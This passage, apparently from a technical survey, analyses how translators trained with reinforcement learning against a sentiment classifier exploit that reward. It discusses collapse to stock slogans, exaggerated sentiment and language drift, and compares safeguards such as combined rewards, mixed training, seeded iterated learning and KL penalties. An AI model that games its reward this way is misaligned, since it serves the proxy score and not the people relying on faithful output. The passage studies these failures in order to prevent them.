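| Harmonic mean, $2R_1R_2/(R_1+R_2)$ | 0.391 | 0.360 | 0.039 |
| $R_2$ if $R_1$ is at least 0.20, otherwise 0 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is a weighted sum with equal weights. A weighted sum trades meaning for sentiment at a fixed rate, so the ranking of the translations depends on the weights. The slogan would outscore the faithful translation if BLEU's weight were below 0.28. The faithful translation would outscore the exaggerated one only if BLEU's weight were above 0.75.

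When the reward is the product of the classifier's probability and BLEU, the same proportional increase in either has the same effect. Raising the probability by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, increases the reward as much as raising BLEU by a tenth, from 0.25 to 0.275. The slogan's reward is almost zero because one of the factors is close to zero.

The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of the two rewards. For the faithful translation, an extra 0.01 of BLEU raises the mean about 13 times as much as an extra 0.01 of classifier probability. Strengthening the sentiment therefore adds little to the mean while BLEU remains low.

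Requiring a minimum quality score excludes the slogan completely. But above the minimum, preserving more meaning doesn't increase the reward, so training can let the translations get worse until they barely meet it. A fixed minimum is also a problem with BLEU, since a good translation may score below 0.20 just because it uses different words from the reference. And if every sample falls short, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing. A gentler rule would deduct a penalty proportional to the shortfall. With a penalty of five times the shortfall, the slogan's reward would be 0.99 − 5 × 0.18 = 0.09.

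### A combined reward for Hindi tourism texts

Kumari, Ekbal and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforced NMT for Sentiment and Content Preservation in Low-resource Scenario*, trained a Hindi–English translator using a weighted harmonic mean. They wanted to preserve meaning while keeping the benefit to the classifier that Tebbifakhr and colleagues had found.

Their data were 9,004 Hindi–English sentence pairs about tourism in India, which three annotators labelled as positive, neutral or negative. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). About two thirds of the pairs came from an existing tourism corpus. The rest were English TripAdvisor reviews that a translator had put into Hindi, so for these the "source" is a translation and the "reference" is the original. Such Hindi may be easier to translate back into English than text originally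 written in Hindi. Kumari and colleagues used 6,000 pairs for training, 900 for development and 1,134 for testing, with equal numbers from each class.

The generic system was a recurrent neural network trained on 1.6 million general sentence pairs. The sentiment classifier was an English BERT model trained on the English side of the 900 development pairs.

For the training itself they used a method called actor-critic. The actor is the translation model. The critic is a second network that predicts the reward from the source text and the words translated so far. Each update has five steps:

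1. The actor samples one translation.
2. The training program calculates its BLEU score and classifier probability, and combines them.
3. It subtracts the critic's prediction from the combined reward.
4. If the result is positive, the actor's update makes the sampled words more probable. If it is negative, the update makes them less probable.
5. The critic's update moves its prediction closer to the actual reward.

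The critic does the same job as a baseline, but it adjusts to each source text and to each point in the translation. It also lets the method make bad samples less probable, which MO-Reinforce can't do.

The combined reward, as printed, is

$$R = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{2R_1R_2}{\beta^2R_1+R_2}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. For the faithful translation in the earlier example, this gives

$$1.25 \times \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.90}{0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.90} \approx 0.584$$

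and for the slogan

$$1.25 \times \frac{2 \times 0.02 \times 0.99}{0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.99} \approx 0.050$$

The faithful translation's reward is nearly twelve times the slogan's, even though their arithmetic means are close (0.575 and 0.505). If the critic had predicted a reward of 0.45 for both, the update would make the faithful translation more probable and the slogan much less probable.

Kumari and colleagues wrote that they wanted to give the two rewards equal weight, but their formula doesn't do that. Dividing the top and bottom by $R_1R_2$ gives

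$$R = \frac{2(1+\beta^2)}{\dfrac{1}{R_1} + \dfrac{\beta^2}{R_2}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight on BLEU is 1 and the weight on the classifier is 0.25, so BLEU counts four times as much. Equal weights would require $\beta = 1$. The extra factor of 2, also unusual, raises the highest possible reward from 1 to 2 but doesn't change which translations rank higher. If the code matches the printed formula, the system was trained mainly to improve BLEU.

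The formula still rewards correcting a wrong label far more than exaggerating a sentiment that is already clear. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 for the faithful translation would add less than 0.004 to the reward. If the same translation had contained an error that lowered the probability to 0.10, the reward would have been 0.385, and correcting the error would add 0.2.

### What the second reward bought

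Kumari and colleagues ran each experiment three times. They compared their system with MO-Reinforce and with continued training, in which the generic system learns only to imitate the reference translations of the 6,000 training sentences.

| Text that the English classifier read | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by the generic system | 19.99 | 88.51 |
| Translation after continued training | 26.88 | 89.68 |
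| Translation after MO-Reinforce | 16.70 | 91.19 |
| Translation after actor-critic, classifier reward only | not reported | 92.17 |
| Translation after actor-critic, combined reward | 24.56 | 91.99 |
| Human English version | – | 94.03 |

The combined reward raised BLEU by 4.57 points and F1 by 3.48 points over the generic system, and both gains were statistically significant. It closed 63% of the F1 gap between the generic system's translations and human English.

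Adding a reward for meaning seems to have barely reduced the classifier's performance. The F1 score was 0.18 points lower than with the classifier reward alone, a difference of about two of the 1,134 test sentences. The gain in BLEU is harder to determine because there is no test score for actor-critic training with only the classifier reward. The combined-reward system scored 7.86 BLEU points higher than MO-Reinforce, but the two differ in training method as well as reward, and the combined-reward system also had 6,000 references to learn from.

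Continued training is the most useful comparison for a developer, because anyone who can calculate the combined reward already has the reference translations that continued training needs. Compared with that simpler method, the combined reward lost 2.32 points of BLEU and gained 2.31 points of F1, or about 26 sentences. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who reads the translations. The F1 gain was measured with the same classifier that supplied the reward, so some of it may reflect that classifier's peculiarities.

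To separate the effects of the two rewards, Kumari and colleagues also trained systems with only BLEU or only the classifier as the reward. They tracked both scores on the development sentences over ten passes through the data. Each single reward improved its own score, while the combined reward improved both more consistently. Higher BLEU scores did not bring higher F1 scores. When they repeated the three runs using plain Reinforce, without the critic, the upward trend was much less clear.

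These experiments support using two rewards instead of one. They don't show that a harmonic mean is the best way to combine them, since none of the runs used a sum or a product. Kumari and colleagues argued that a weighted sum would require a tedious search for good weights, but the harmonic mean also has a weight, $\beta$.

### Where BLEU and the classifier disagree

BLEU treats a word that carries sentiment like any other word. The translations show the consequences:

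| Human English version | Combined reward | BLEU reward only |
|---|---|---|
| people are "so helpful and caring" | "helpful and care" | "helpful and careless" |
| a temple is "hugely depressing" | "very disappointing" | "very fruitfully" |
| "the sarovar was full of dirt" | "the lake was full of gandgar" | "the sarovar was full of dirt" |
| "great experience. never miss it." | "the excellent experience. it is not going." | "the excellent experience is not known." |

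In the first two rows, the system trained only on BLEU reversed the sentiment by getting a single word wrong. Suppose that "careless" lowers BLEU from 0.25 to 0.24 and the classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.10. A reward based on BLEU alone would barely change, but the combined reward would fall from 0.584 to 0.375.

In the last two rows, the classifier did worse on the combined-reward system's translations. In the third row, that system failed to translate the Hindi word for dirt, so the classifier labelled the sentence neutral. In the fourth, neither system conveyed the advice not to miss the experience, but the classifier correctly labelled the BLEU-trained system's version positive and wrongly labelled the combined-reward system's version negative.

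An evaluator who compared such cases found that the combined reward was more likely to preserve sentiment, and that some of the extra BLEU points came from function words. But no one rated adequacy or fluency, and some of the outputs are poor English. The classifier correctly labelled one sentence about Dehradun's pleasant summers even though it gave the city's altitude twice and ended with "in the 21st". A system can therefore lose a lot of meaning and still score 24.56 BLEU, far above the near-zero scores of a collapsed system.

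### Why MO-Reinforce didn't collapse this time

MO-Reinforce lost 3.29 points of BLEU on the tourism sentences. In 2019, it had lost nearly all of them, with no reward for meaning in either case. The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | German and Italian tweets, 2019 | Hindi tourism sentences, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model | Transformer | recurrent network with attention |
| Generic system's BLEU | 30.48 and 28.68 | 19.99 |
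| Texts for adaptation | 772 tweets, some repeated | 6,000 sentences |
| Classes | positive, negative | positive, neutral, negative |
| Classifier's training data | 1.6 million tweets | 900 tourism sentences |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Optimiser | SGD | apparently Adam |

Any of these differences might matter. A neutral class could help, because many neutral tourism sentences state facts, and a faithful translation of a fact may already earn nearly the full reward. But a third class doesn't remove the incentive to collapse, since three stock sentences, one for each class, would be enough to earn the reward. The learning rate was lower in 2021, which suggests smaller steps, but the rates aren't directly comparable because Adam rescales every step and SGD doesn't. Training may also have stopped before the model settled on a stock sentence, since Kumari and colleagues trained for at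 most ten passes.

They did find signs of exaggeration. With the generic system, the classifier wrongly labelled 4.8% of the test sentences as neutral when they were really positive or negative. MO-Reinforce reduced this to 2.0%. But the share of sentences that were neutral and received a positive label rose from 2.8% to 4.0%. (The published breakdown for the combined reward repeats the figures for continued training. They add up to an error rate of 10.5%, which doesn't fit an F1 of 91.99, so they are probably a copying mistake.)

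Neither group changed these conditions one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. The abstract of Tebbifakhr's October 2021 doctoral thesis lists a related study of the trade-off between machine-oriented and human-oriented criteria among the contributions, but gives no figures for it.

### Starting from a translator that already knows the subject

A follow-up, *Sentiment Preservation in Review Translation using Curriculum-based Re-inforcement Framework* (Kumari, Chennabasavraj and colleagues, 2021), applied the same formula to translating French restaurant reviews into English and English product reviews into Hindi. This time the starting models had already learned from reviews of the same kind. Reinforcement learning used a subset of those reviews, with sentiment labels added, so the models had seen the references before.

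The follow-up also introduced a curriculum, presenting the training texts in order of difficulty. The starting model translated every text, and the program ranked the texts by their combined reward. Each pass through the data then began with the highest-ranked texts.

| Training | French–English BLEU | French–English F1 | English–Hindi BLEU | English–Hindi F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.02 | 75.31 | 27.87 | 73.14 |
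| MO-Reinforce | 24.99 | 75.33 | 28.01 | 73.42 |
| Actor-critic, classifier reward only | 25.04 | 75.43 | 27.97 | 73.12 |
| Actor-critic, combined reward | 25.18 | 75.39 | 28.13 | 73.29 |
| The same, easiest texts first | 25.26 | 75.38 | 28.18 | 73.22 |

The gains from the combined reward were tiny, though Kumari and colleagues reported that they were statistically significant. The largest gain in F1, 0.15 points, amounts to fewer than four of 2,400 English product reviews. Ordering the texts by difficulty added less than 0.1 points of BLEU and slightly lowered F1 in both languages. The BLEU score of MO-Reinforce, which had no reward for meaning, also barely changed.

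One explanation is that the starting models had little left to learn from these texts. If so, much of the larger gain on tourism sentences may have come from adapting a general translator to a new subject. But the learning rates were also ten and a hundred times smaller than in the tourism experiment, so the models may not have changed much. A developer should at least run continued training first and check whether a classifier reward still adds anything.

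### The price of references

The English side of the 6,000 tourism training pairs has 97,870 words and punctuation marks, which would take a translator producing 2,500 words a day about eight working weeks. Correcting machine translations can reduce that time. In the follow-up, human translators checked the output of Google Translate. With references made this way, BLEU may give higher scores to wording similar to Google's.

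Kumari and colleagues also tested Italian tweets, for which they had no reference translations and could use only the classifier reward. The generic system's translations had an F1 score of 53.15. Actor-critic training raised it to 55.42 and MO-Reinforce to 57.92. An Italian classifier that read the original tweets scored 68.00, so translating lowered the score by at least 10 points. Kumari and colleagues suggested that the tweets were too noisy and too different from the translator's training texts.

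The translated scores are even weaker than they look. The test set had 734 negative and 316 positive tweets, and Kumari and colleagues described their F1 as weighted by class size. A system that labelled every tweet negative would then score

$$\frac{734}{1050} \times \frac{2 \times 0.699 \times 1}{0.699 + 1} \approx 0.575$$

or 57.5. Even MO-Reinforce barely exceeded that.

In 2019, Tebbifakhr and colleagues found the opposite on a different set of Italian tweets, where MO-Reinforce scored 84.5 and an Italian classifier scored 75.6 on the untranslated tweets. Translating Italian tweets into English can therefore help or hurt classification. Both the tweets and the translation models differed between the two experiments, so it's unclear which caused the opposite results.

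### Lessons from style transfer

Researchers have faced a similar conflict in text style transfer, which means rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its content, such as making an informal message formal or a negative review positive. The usual reward for style is a classifier's probability for the target style, which a system can raise by dropping the content. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey, describes several systems that add rewards for content and fluency, though these systems still rely heavily on the style classifier.

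Many of these systems add the rewards together. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) simply adds a content score to the classifier's probability. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives style a weight of 0.6, content 0.3 and completeness 0.1. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020) tunes the weights on development data for stable training and a balance between style and content. The nominal weights can mislead, because with some training methods the reward with the larger fluctuations dominates the sum, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) found for translation.

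A low weight on the content reward may be enough if another part of the training helps preserve meaning. In *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021) gave the style classifier's reward a weight of 1 and a BLEU reward a weight of 0.2. They added both to supervised training on human-written pairs of formal and informal sentences. The classifier reward consistently improved style, but the BLEU reward helped little by itself. *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (2020) had also combined a BLEU reward with training on human-written pairs.

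Lai and colleagues suggested that their pretrained models already preserved most of the content. On texts about entertainment and music, the pretrained model BART reached a BLEU score of 54.7 when trained on a tenth of the sentence pairs, while a model without pretraining reached only 40.3 with all of them. This suggests that translation could need fewer than 6,000 references if a strong pretrained model were trained further on both the references and the classifier reward. However, the evidence comes from rewriting English, where a model can preserve most of the content by copying most of the input, which a translator can't do.

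Another approach changes the classifier reward. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) rewards a text for matching a requested strength, such as positive rather than very positive. In translation, this reward would discourage exaggeration, but it would need source texts labelled for strength of sentiment. It also wouldn't stop a system from giving the same stock sentence for every source text at a given level.

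### Rewarding content without references

Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, rewarded content without using references. They trained two models together, one that rewrites negative reviews as positive and one that does the reverse. The content reward for a rewritten review is the probability that the reverse model reconstructs the original from it. They combined this reward with the classifier's probability using the same formula as Kumari and colleagues, also with $\beta = 0.5$ but without the extra factor of 2.

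In translation, the reverse model would translate the English back into German. "I'm happy" could come from thousands of German tweets, so the model would give any one of them a tiny probability. A developer would need only source texts, labels and a second translation model. But raw probabilities of whole sentences are extremely small even for good translations, so the developer would need to put the two rewards on similar scales before combining them. The reverse model is also learned, so training could exploit its mistakes.

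Scores for other systems on the same restaurant reviews show why the choice of average matters. One baseline system retrieved a similar existing review with the desired sentiment instead of rewriting the input. The style classifier accepted 96.0% of its outputs, but their BLEU score against human rewrites was only 2.9. For another system, MultiDec, the acceptance rate was 50.2% and the BLEU score was 27.9. The arithmetic mean of the two scores ranks retrieval higher, at 49.5 to 39.1, but the harmonic mean ranks MultiDec much higher, at 35.9 to 5.7. The classifier accepted only 74.0% of the human rewrites, so a higher acceptance rate clearly did not mean better text.

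Luo and colleagues also found that the two rewards together didn't protect fluency. Given a complaint about "really slow and lazy service", a model trained only with reinforcement learning might write "really great and great service". This scores well with the classifier and keeps enough of the original for a high content reward. To prevent this, they alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on sentence pairs. The reverse model generated one side of each pair, so this step didn't need references either. They ran it after every update at first, then gradually less often.

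Three annotators then rated the results for the restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. A rewrite counted as successful if it received at least 4 for style, content and fluency.

| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Ordinary training only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

Adding ordinary training raised fluency by 0.58 points and content by 0.25, while the style rating fell by 0.18.

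## Limiting how far the output drifts from ordinary language

Several other safeguards need no reference translations. They limit how far training can move the translator from ordinary language, or from the generic system it started as. Researchers call it language drift when a model rewarded only for success at a task gradually stops producing output that resembles ordinary language.

Tebbifakhr and colleagues' tweet translations were too short to reveal much about drift. A game with two translation models shows it much more clearly.

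### A translation game that damaged the English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected a French–English translation model to an English–German one and scored only the final German. The English therefore served only to pass information from one program to another, as it does when a translation is fed to a downstream classifier.

Lee and colleagues first trained both models on translated TED talks, then trained them together on photo captions that exist in French, English and German. The French–English model's reward was the log probability that the English–German model gave to the correct German caption. They updated the French–English model using REINFORCE with a baseline, and trained the English–German model in the ordinary way to produce the correct German from the English it received. They used the English captions only to measure drift.

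| Further training | BLEU, English | BLEU, German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English–German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |

Training both models raised the German score by 8.21 points and lowered the English score by 14.80. Training only the English–German model, which left the English unchanged, raised the German score by 6.07 points, so letting the English drift added only 2.14.

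One caption reads "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". After joint training, the English output became "a old teaching black watching on the table", with the last word repeated several times. The German still described an older man in black looking at the table. In one run, the French–English model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

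The tweet translations were fluent but conveyed almost nothing, whereas this English was broken but still carried most of the content into the German. This difference comes from the rewards, because a German caption must mention the man, the jacket and the table to be correct, while a sentiment label can be correct without them. Neither reward requires good grammar.

The model also used common words less often, possibly because they help least in telling one caption from another. It used more distinct words and word pieces across all captions than before (3,197 instead of 2,867), but it repeated itself more within a caption, where the share of distinct items fell from 87% to 65%. The repetition would probably have been worse if Lee and colleagues hadn't capped each English sentence at the length of the French one.

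### Adding a language model or images to the reward

Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to the reward. One was the log probability of the English sentence under a separate language model trained only on English text. The other measured how well a pretrained model could match the sentence to the right photograph.

| Added to the reward | BLEU, English | BLEU, German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.38 | 24.51 |
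| Images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Language model trained on Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Language model trained on captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Wikipedia language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Caption language model and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The language model prevented most of the loss in English, especially if it had learned from similar text, and the German improved as well. Images added another one or two points. But BLEU hides what the language model failed to protect. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the output contained a word that was in the English reference, this time on TED talks:

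| Added to the reward | Determiners ("the", "a") | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| Language model | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| Language model and images | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

The language model brought back the small grammatical words but hardly any nouns or verbs, and adjectives became rarer. In the caption about the old man, the grammar improved but the jacket was no longer black. The output also contained far too many quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models.

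A language model would be an even worse safeguard for a sentiment translator, because its score doesn't depend on the source. In the earlier perplexity example, a language model gave "I'm happy" a probability of 0.0006 and "We lost the final on penalties" about 0.0000000007. If "I'm sorry" is as probable as "I'm happy", the logarithms are −7.4 for the stock sentence and −21.1 for the faithful one. Adding these logarithms to the reward with a weight of 0.1 would give "I'm sorry" an advantage of 1.37, more than the classifier's entire range from 0 to 1, so the language model would speed up the collapse. Averaging the logarithm over the words would shrink the advantage to about 0.05, but it would still favour the stock sentence.

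In the translation game this didn't happen, because the German reward required content.

### Drift with a reader that doesn't change

The two models in the game changed together, so "punk" could come to mean "child". A downstream classifier stays fixed, so it can't learn a private code. But an experiment with a question-answering program suggests that a translator can still learn odd language that happens to suit the classifier.

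Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, trained a model to rewrite questions for BiDAF, a program that picks answers out of search results. BiDAF did not change during this training. The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in lower case and with the most common words removed. The rewriter started as a translation model trained on United Nations documents and then on English paraphrases. Its reward was the word overlap, measured as F1, between BiDAF's answer and the correct one.

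The answer to one clue is the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi. Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter turned this clue into "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" BiDAF answered better with the later rewrites. Its F1 on the test questions was 36.8, compared with 34.6 for the original clues and 31.0 for the earlier rewrites. But after reinforcement learning, the rewriter's BLEU score on a separate paraphrasing test fell from 11.4 to 8.6, and 99.8% of its questions began with "What is name".

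A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), examined this language in detail. The average rewrite had grown from 6.3 to 11.9 words. Rewrites repeated informative words, and 12.5% contained several forms of the same word. Search engines have long used similar techniques, such as giving more weight to rare words and reducing words to their stems. Some rewrites contained invented words like "densey" for "dense", which may still work because BiDAF also processes words letter by letter.

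Buck and colleagues also had to remove "What is name" from every rewrite before measuring fluency with a language model, because the phrase's common words made the rewrites look more fluent than they were.

Training sometimes collapsed, and the rewriter produced the same meaningless question for every clue. This still earned some reward, because BiDAF tends to pick plausible-looking answers whatever the question. Buck and colleagues usually prevented the collapse with an entropy bonus, which rewards the rewriter for spreading its probability over more words. Too large a bonus could make the output random. The bonus also doesn't keep the output grammatical, since the model that produced the "What is name" questions was trained with it.

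### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the translation game with a different training method. Instead of using Reinforce, they passed the German model's error signal back to the French–English model through an approximation. The English still drifted. Joint training gained 11.32 BLEU points in German and lost 10.2 in English. (Their detailed results, taken at the point of the best German score, show a larger loss in English, from 29.39 to 14.5.)

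Raters who compared the English captions without seeing the French also preferred the original model's version to the drifted one 84% of the time. Together with the scores, this makes the game the clearest evidence that optimising for another program can damage the intermediate language itself as well as remove content from it.

Seeded iterated learning limits this damage without any English references for the captions. It borrows an idea from research on how languages change when each generation learns from the previous one. Each round works as follows:

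1. Copy the current pair of models, the students, to create a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the German for 4,000 steps. Their German improves, but their English starts to drift.
3. Let the French–English teacher translate French captions, and train the French–English student to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
4. Train the English–German student for 300 steps on the English that the other student now produces.
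5. Discard the teachers and begin the next round with the students.

The imitation phase is short, so the student should learn the teacher's regular patterns better than its erratic ones. The results fit this explanation. In most rounds, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure early and went back to joint training, the English score dropped quickly.

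The table compares it with a length limit and with mixed training, which adds ordinary training on the original sentence pairs to every update. The last column shows how often a program picked the right photograph out of 20 when given the English caption.

| Training | BLEU, English | BLEU, German | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| Joint, no safeguard | 14.5 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
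| Joint, with a length limit | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Mixed, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Mixed, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Mixed, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning reached the highest German score with no loss in English, but the English was not very good to begin with. A sentence that should have read "The skiers are in front of the lodge" came out as "the health are in front of the bed" before the game and "the dataare are ahead of the datad" after it. Raters who saw the French preferred the new translation to the original model's in 60% of comparisons, while raters who saw only the English preferred the original model's in 59%. Neither preference was statistically significant.

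The method would probably help a sentiment translator less, because imitation filters out irregular language and "I'm happy" is regular. A student could learn to produce that sentence faster than it could learn to translate faithfully. A maximum length would not prevent this output either.

### Mixing in ordinary training

Mixed training is simpler and needs only the sentence pairs used to train the generic system. In the table, a weight of 1 on ordinary training kept the English intact and gave a German score within a point of the best. A weight of 0.1 was too low to protect the English, and a weight of 5 lowered the German score by 2.71 points compared with a weight of 1.

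In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that this protection didn't last. The English score under mixed training suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and did so repeatedly. A higher weight only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the German score. Around the time of the collapse, the two objectives began to pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect that this conflict arose because the ordinary training used TED talks and the game used captions, though they say the exact mechanism is unclear. If they are right, a developer should mix in sentence pairs that resemble the texts to be classified.

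Seeded iterated learning had a different weakness in these experiments. Its French–English model gave human translations a much lower probability than the mixed-training model did. The supervised variant combines the two methods by adding ordinary training to the teachers' phase, while the student still only imitates. It avoided the late collapse, ended with the highest English score and did about as well in German. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning alone did, but a lower one than mixed training did. Adding human sentence pairs to the student's imitation data instead was unstable and worked less well.

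### The KL penalty

A KL penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows as the model moves away from a reference policy. The natural reference for a translator is a frozen copy of the generic system, $p_0$. For one source text, the objective becomes

$$J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta \ln (p_\theta/p_0)$ from the reward of each sampled translation. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.02 and that training has raised a slogan's probability from 0.000001 to 0.5. The logarithm is 13.1, so a reward of 0.99 shrinks to 0.73. If a faithful translation has meanwhile fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, its logarithm is negative, and its reward rises from 0.80 to 0.81. The faithful translation now earns more, and training pushes it back up.

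These pressures balance at a distribution that has a simple formula:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $\Delta(y) = \beta \ln Z + \beta \ln (p^*/p_0)$, and substitute it into the objective. The terms with $p_0$ cancel, leaving

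$$J = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The second term is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating beliefs. The generic system's probabilities are the prior, the factor $e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $p^*$ is the posterior. Without the penalty there is no prior, and the optimum puts all the probability on the outputs with the highest reward. They note that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They also concede that a single best output may be all anyone wants from a translator. In sentiment translation, however, thousands of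 different tweets share the same best output.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Suppose a faithful translation has a probability of 0.2 under the generic system and a reward of 0.80, while a slogan has a probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 0.99. At the optimum, they are equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{0.99 - 0.80}{\ln(0.2/0.000001)} = \frac{0.19}{12.2} \approx 0.016$$

With a larger $\beta$, the faithful translation is more likely than the slogan. But the classifier may mislabel the faithful translation, as it did when it labelled "Great, the pizza came cold and without cheese" as praise. If this lowers the faithful translation's reward to 0.05, the two are equally likely at a $\beta$ of 0.94/12.2, or about 0.077. The table shows the slogan's probability at the optimum divided by the faithful translation's.

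| $\beta$ | Faithful translation read correctly (reward 0.80) | Faithful translation misread (reward 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 730 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | more than $10^{15}$ |
| 0.01 | 890 | more than $10^{35}$ |

At 0.05, the penalty protects tweets that the classifier already labels correctly but not the ones it mislabels, which are the tweets the developer wanted to optimise for.

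A stronger penalty can still allow improvement if the classifier labels some faithful translation correctly. "Typical! The pizza came cold and without cheese" might have a probability of 0.001 under the generic system and a reward of 0.90. If only these three translations were possible and $\beta$ were 0.1, this one would get 96% of the probability, the misread version 4% and the slogan 0.2%. It remains the most likely of the three for any $\beta$ between about 0.013 and 0.16. Within that range, the penalty allows a small change of wording that corrects the label but prevents the large change that removes the content.

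The right range of $\beta$ differs from text to text, but the same $\beta$ is normally used for all of them. Short texts are more likely to be replaced by a stock sentence, because such a sentence is less unusual as a translation of them. The generic system in an earlier example gave "Holiday at last" a probability of 0.144 and "I'm happy" 0.00004. If the classifier's error on "Holiday at last" were as large as on the pizza tweet, "I'm happy" would catch up at a $\beta$ of about 0.115, compared with 0.077 for the pizza tweet.

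The choice of reward also affects how far the output drifts. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and $\beta$ is 1, the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ equals that probability. The optimum is then the generic system's distribution, narrowed to translations that the classifier labels correctly. Even in the misread case, the faithful translation has a weight of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 against less than 0.000001 for the slogan, so it stays about 10,000 times as likely. The drawback is that "Typical!", with a weight of only 0.0009, doesn't overtake the faithful translation either.

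All of this describes the best possible policy under the objective, which training may not reach. MO-Reinforce's selection step prevents it from following the gradient of this objective. Subtracting the penalty before the selection would at least stop it from choosing translations that have already drifted far, but the formula for the optimum would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

### Staying close to a translator or to a language model

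The penalty preserves only the properties that the reference policy captures. If the reference is a language model that is not conditioned on the source, the optimum is that model's distribution over English text, multiplied by the factor for the reward. Only the reward then connects the output to the source. With a very large $\beta$, the translator would produce random, fluent English.

When the generic system is the reference, a very large $\beta$ reproduces the ordinary translation. The generic system has learned both to write English and to convey the source, so staying close to it protects fluency and adequacy. This protection is only partial because the penalty also preserves the generic system's mistakes. For instance, correcting the earlier "I will return insurance" would count as a departure and lower the reward.

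Lu and colleagues tested a KL penalty towards a language model trained on captions. It gave worse scores in both German and English than training with no safeguard, which they attributed to the part of the KL divergence that rewards high entropy. When they removed that part and kept only the reward for probable English, both scores were better than with no safeguard, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. They did not test a penalty towards the generic translator, so these results are evidence only against using the caption model as the reference.

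More recent evidence from language models also shows that the penalty limits beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning to limit unwanted changes in the models' behaviour. A larger coefficient generally reduced both kinds of change in both model families tested. For a translator, the penalty would discourage correcting a sentiment word as well as dropping a clause.

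### Stopping early instead

A developer can also leave the reward alone and stop training once the KL divergence from the generic system reaches a limit. The divergence is easy to estimate by averaging $\ln(p_\theta/p_0)$ over sampled translations. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a threshold. It cites experiments in which a penalty brought more proxy reward for the same divergence but no more true reward. PPO, the usual training algorithm for language models, already limits how far the model moves in each step, so even the runs without a penalty were partly constrained.

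So a KL penalty may make the reward curve look better without improving the translator. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian interpretation offers little guidance on when to stop or how to set $\beta$. The developer still has to decide both using independent tests of the translations.

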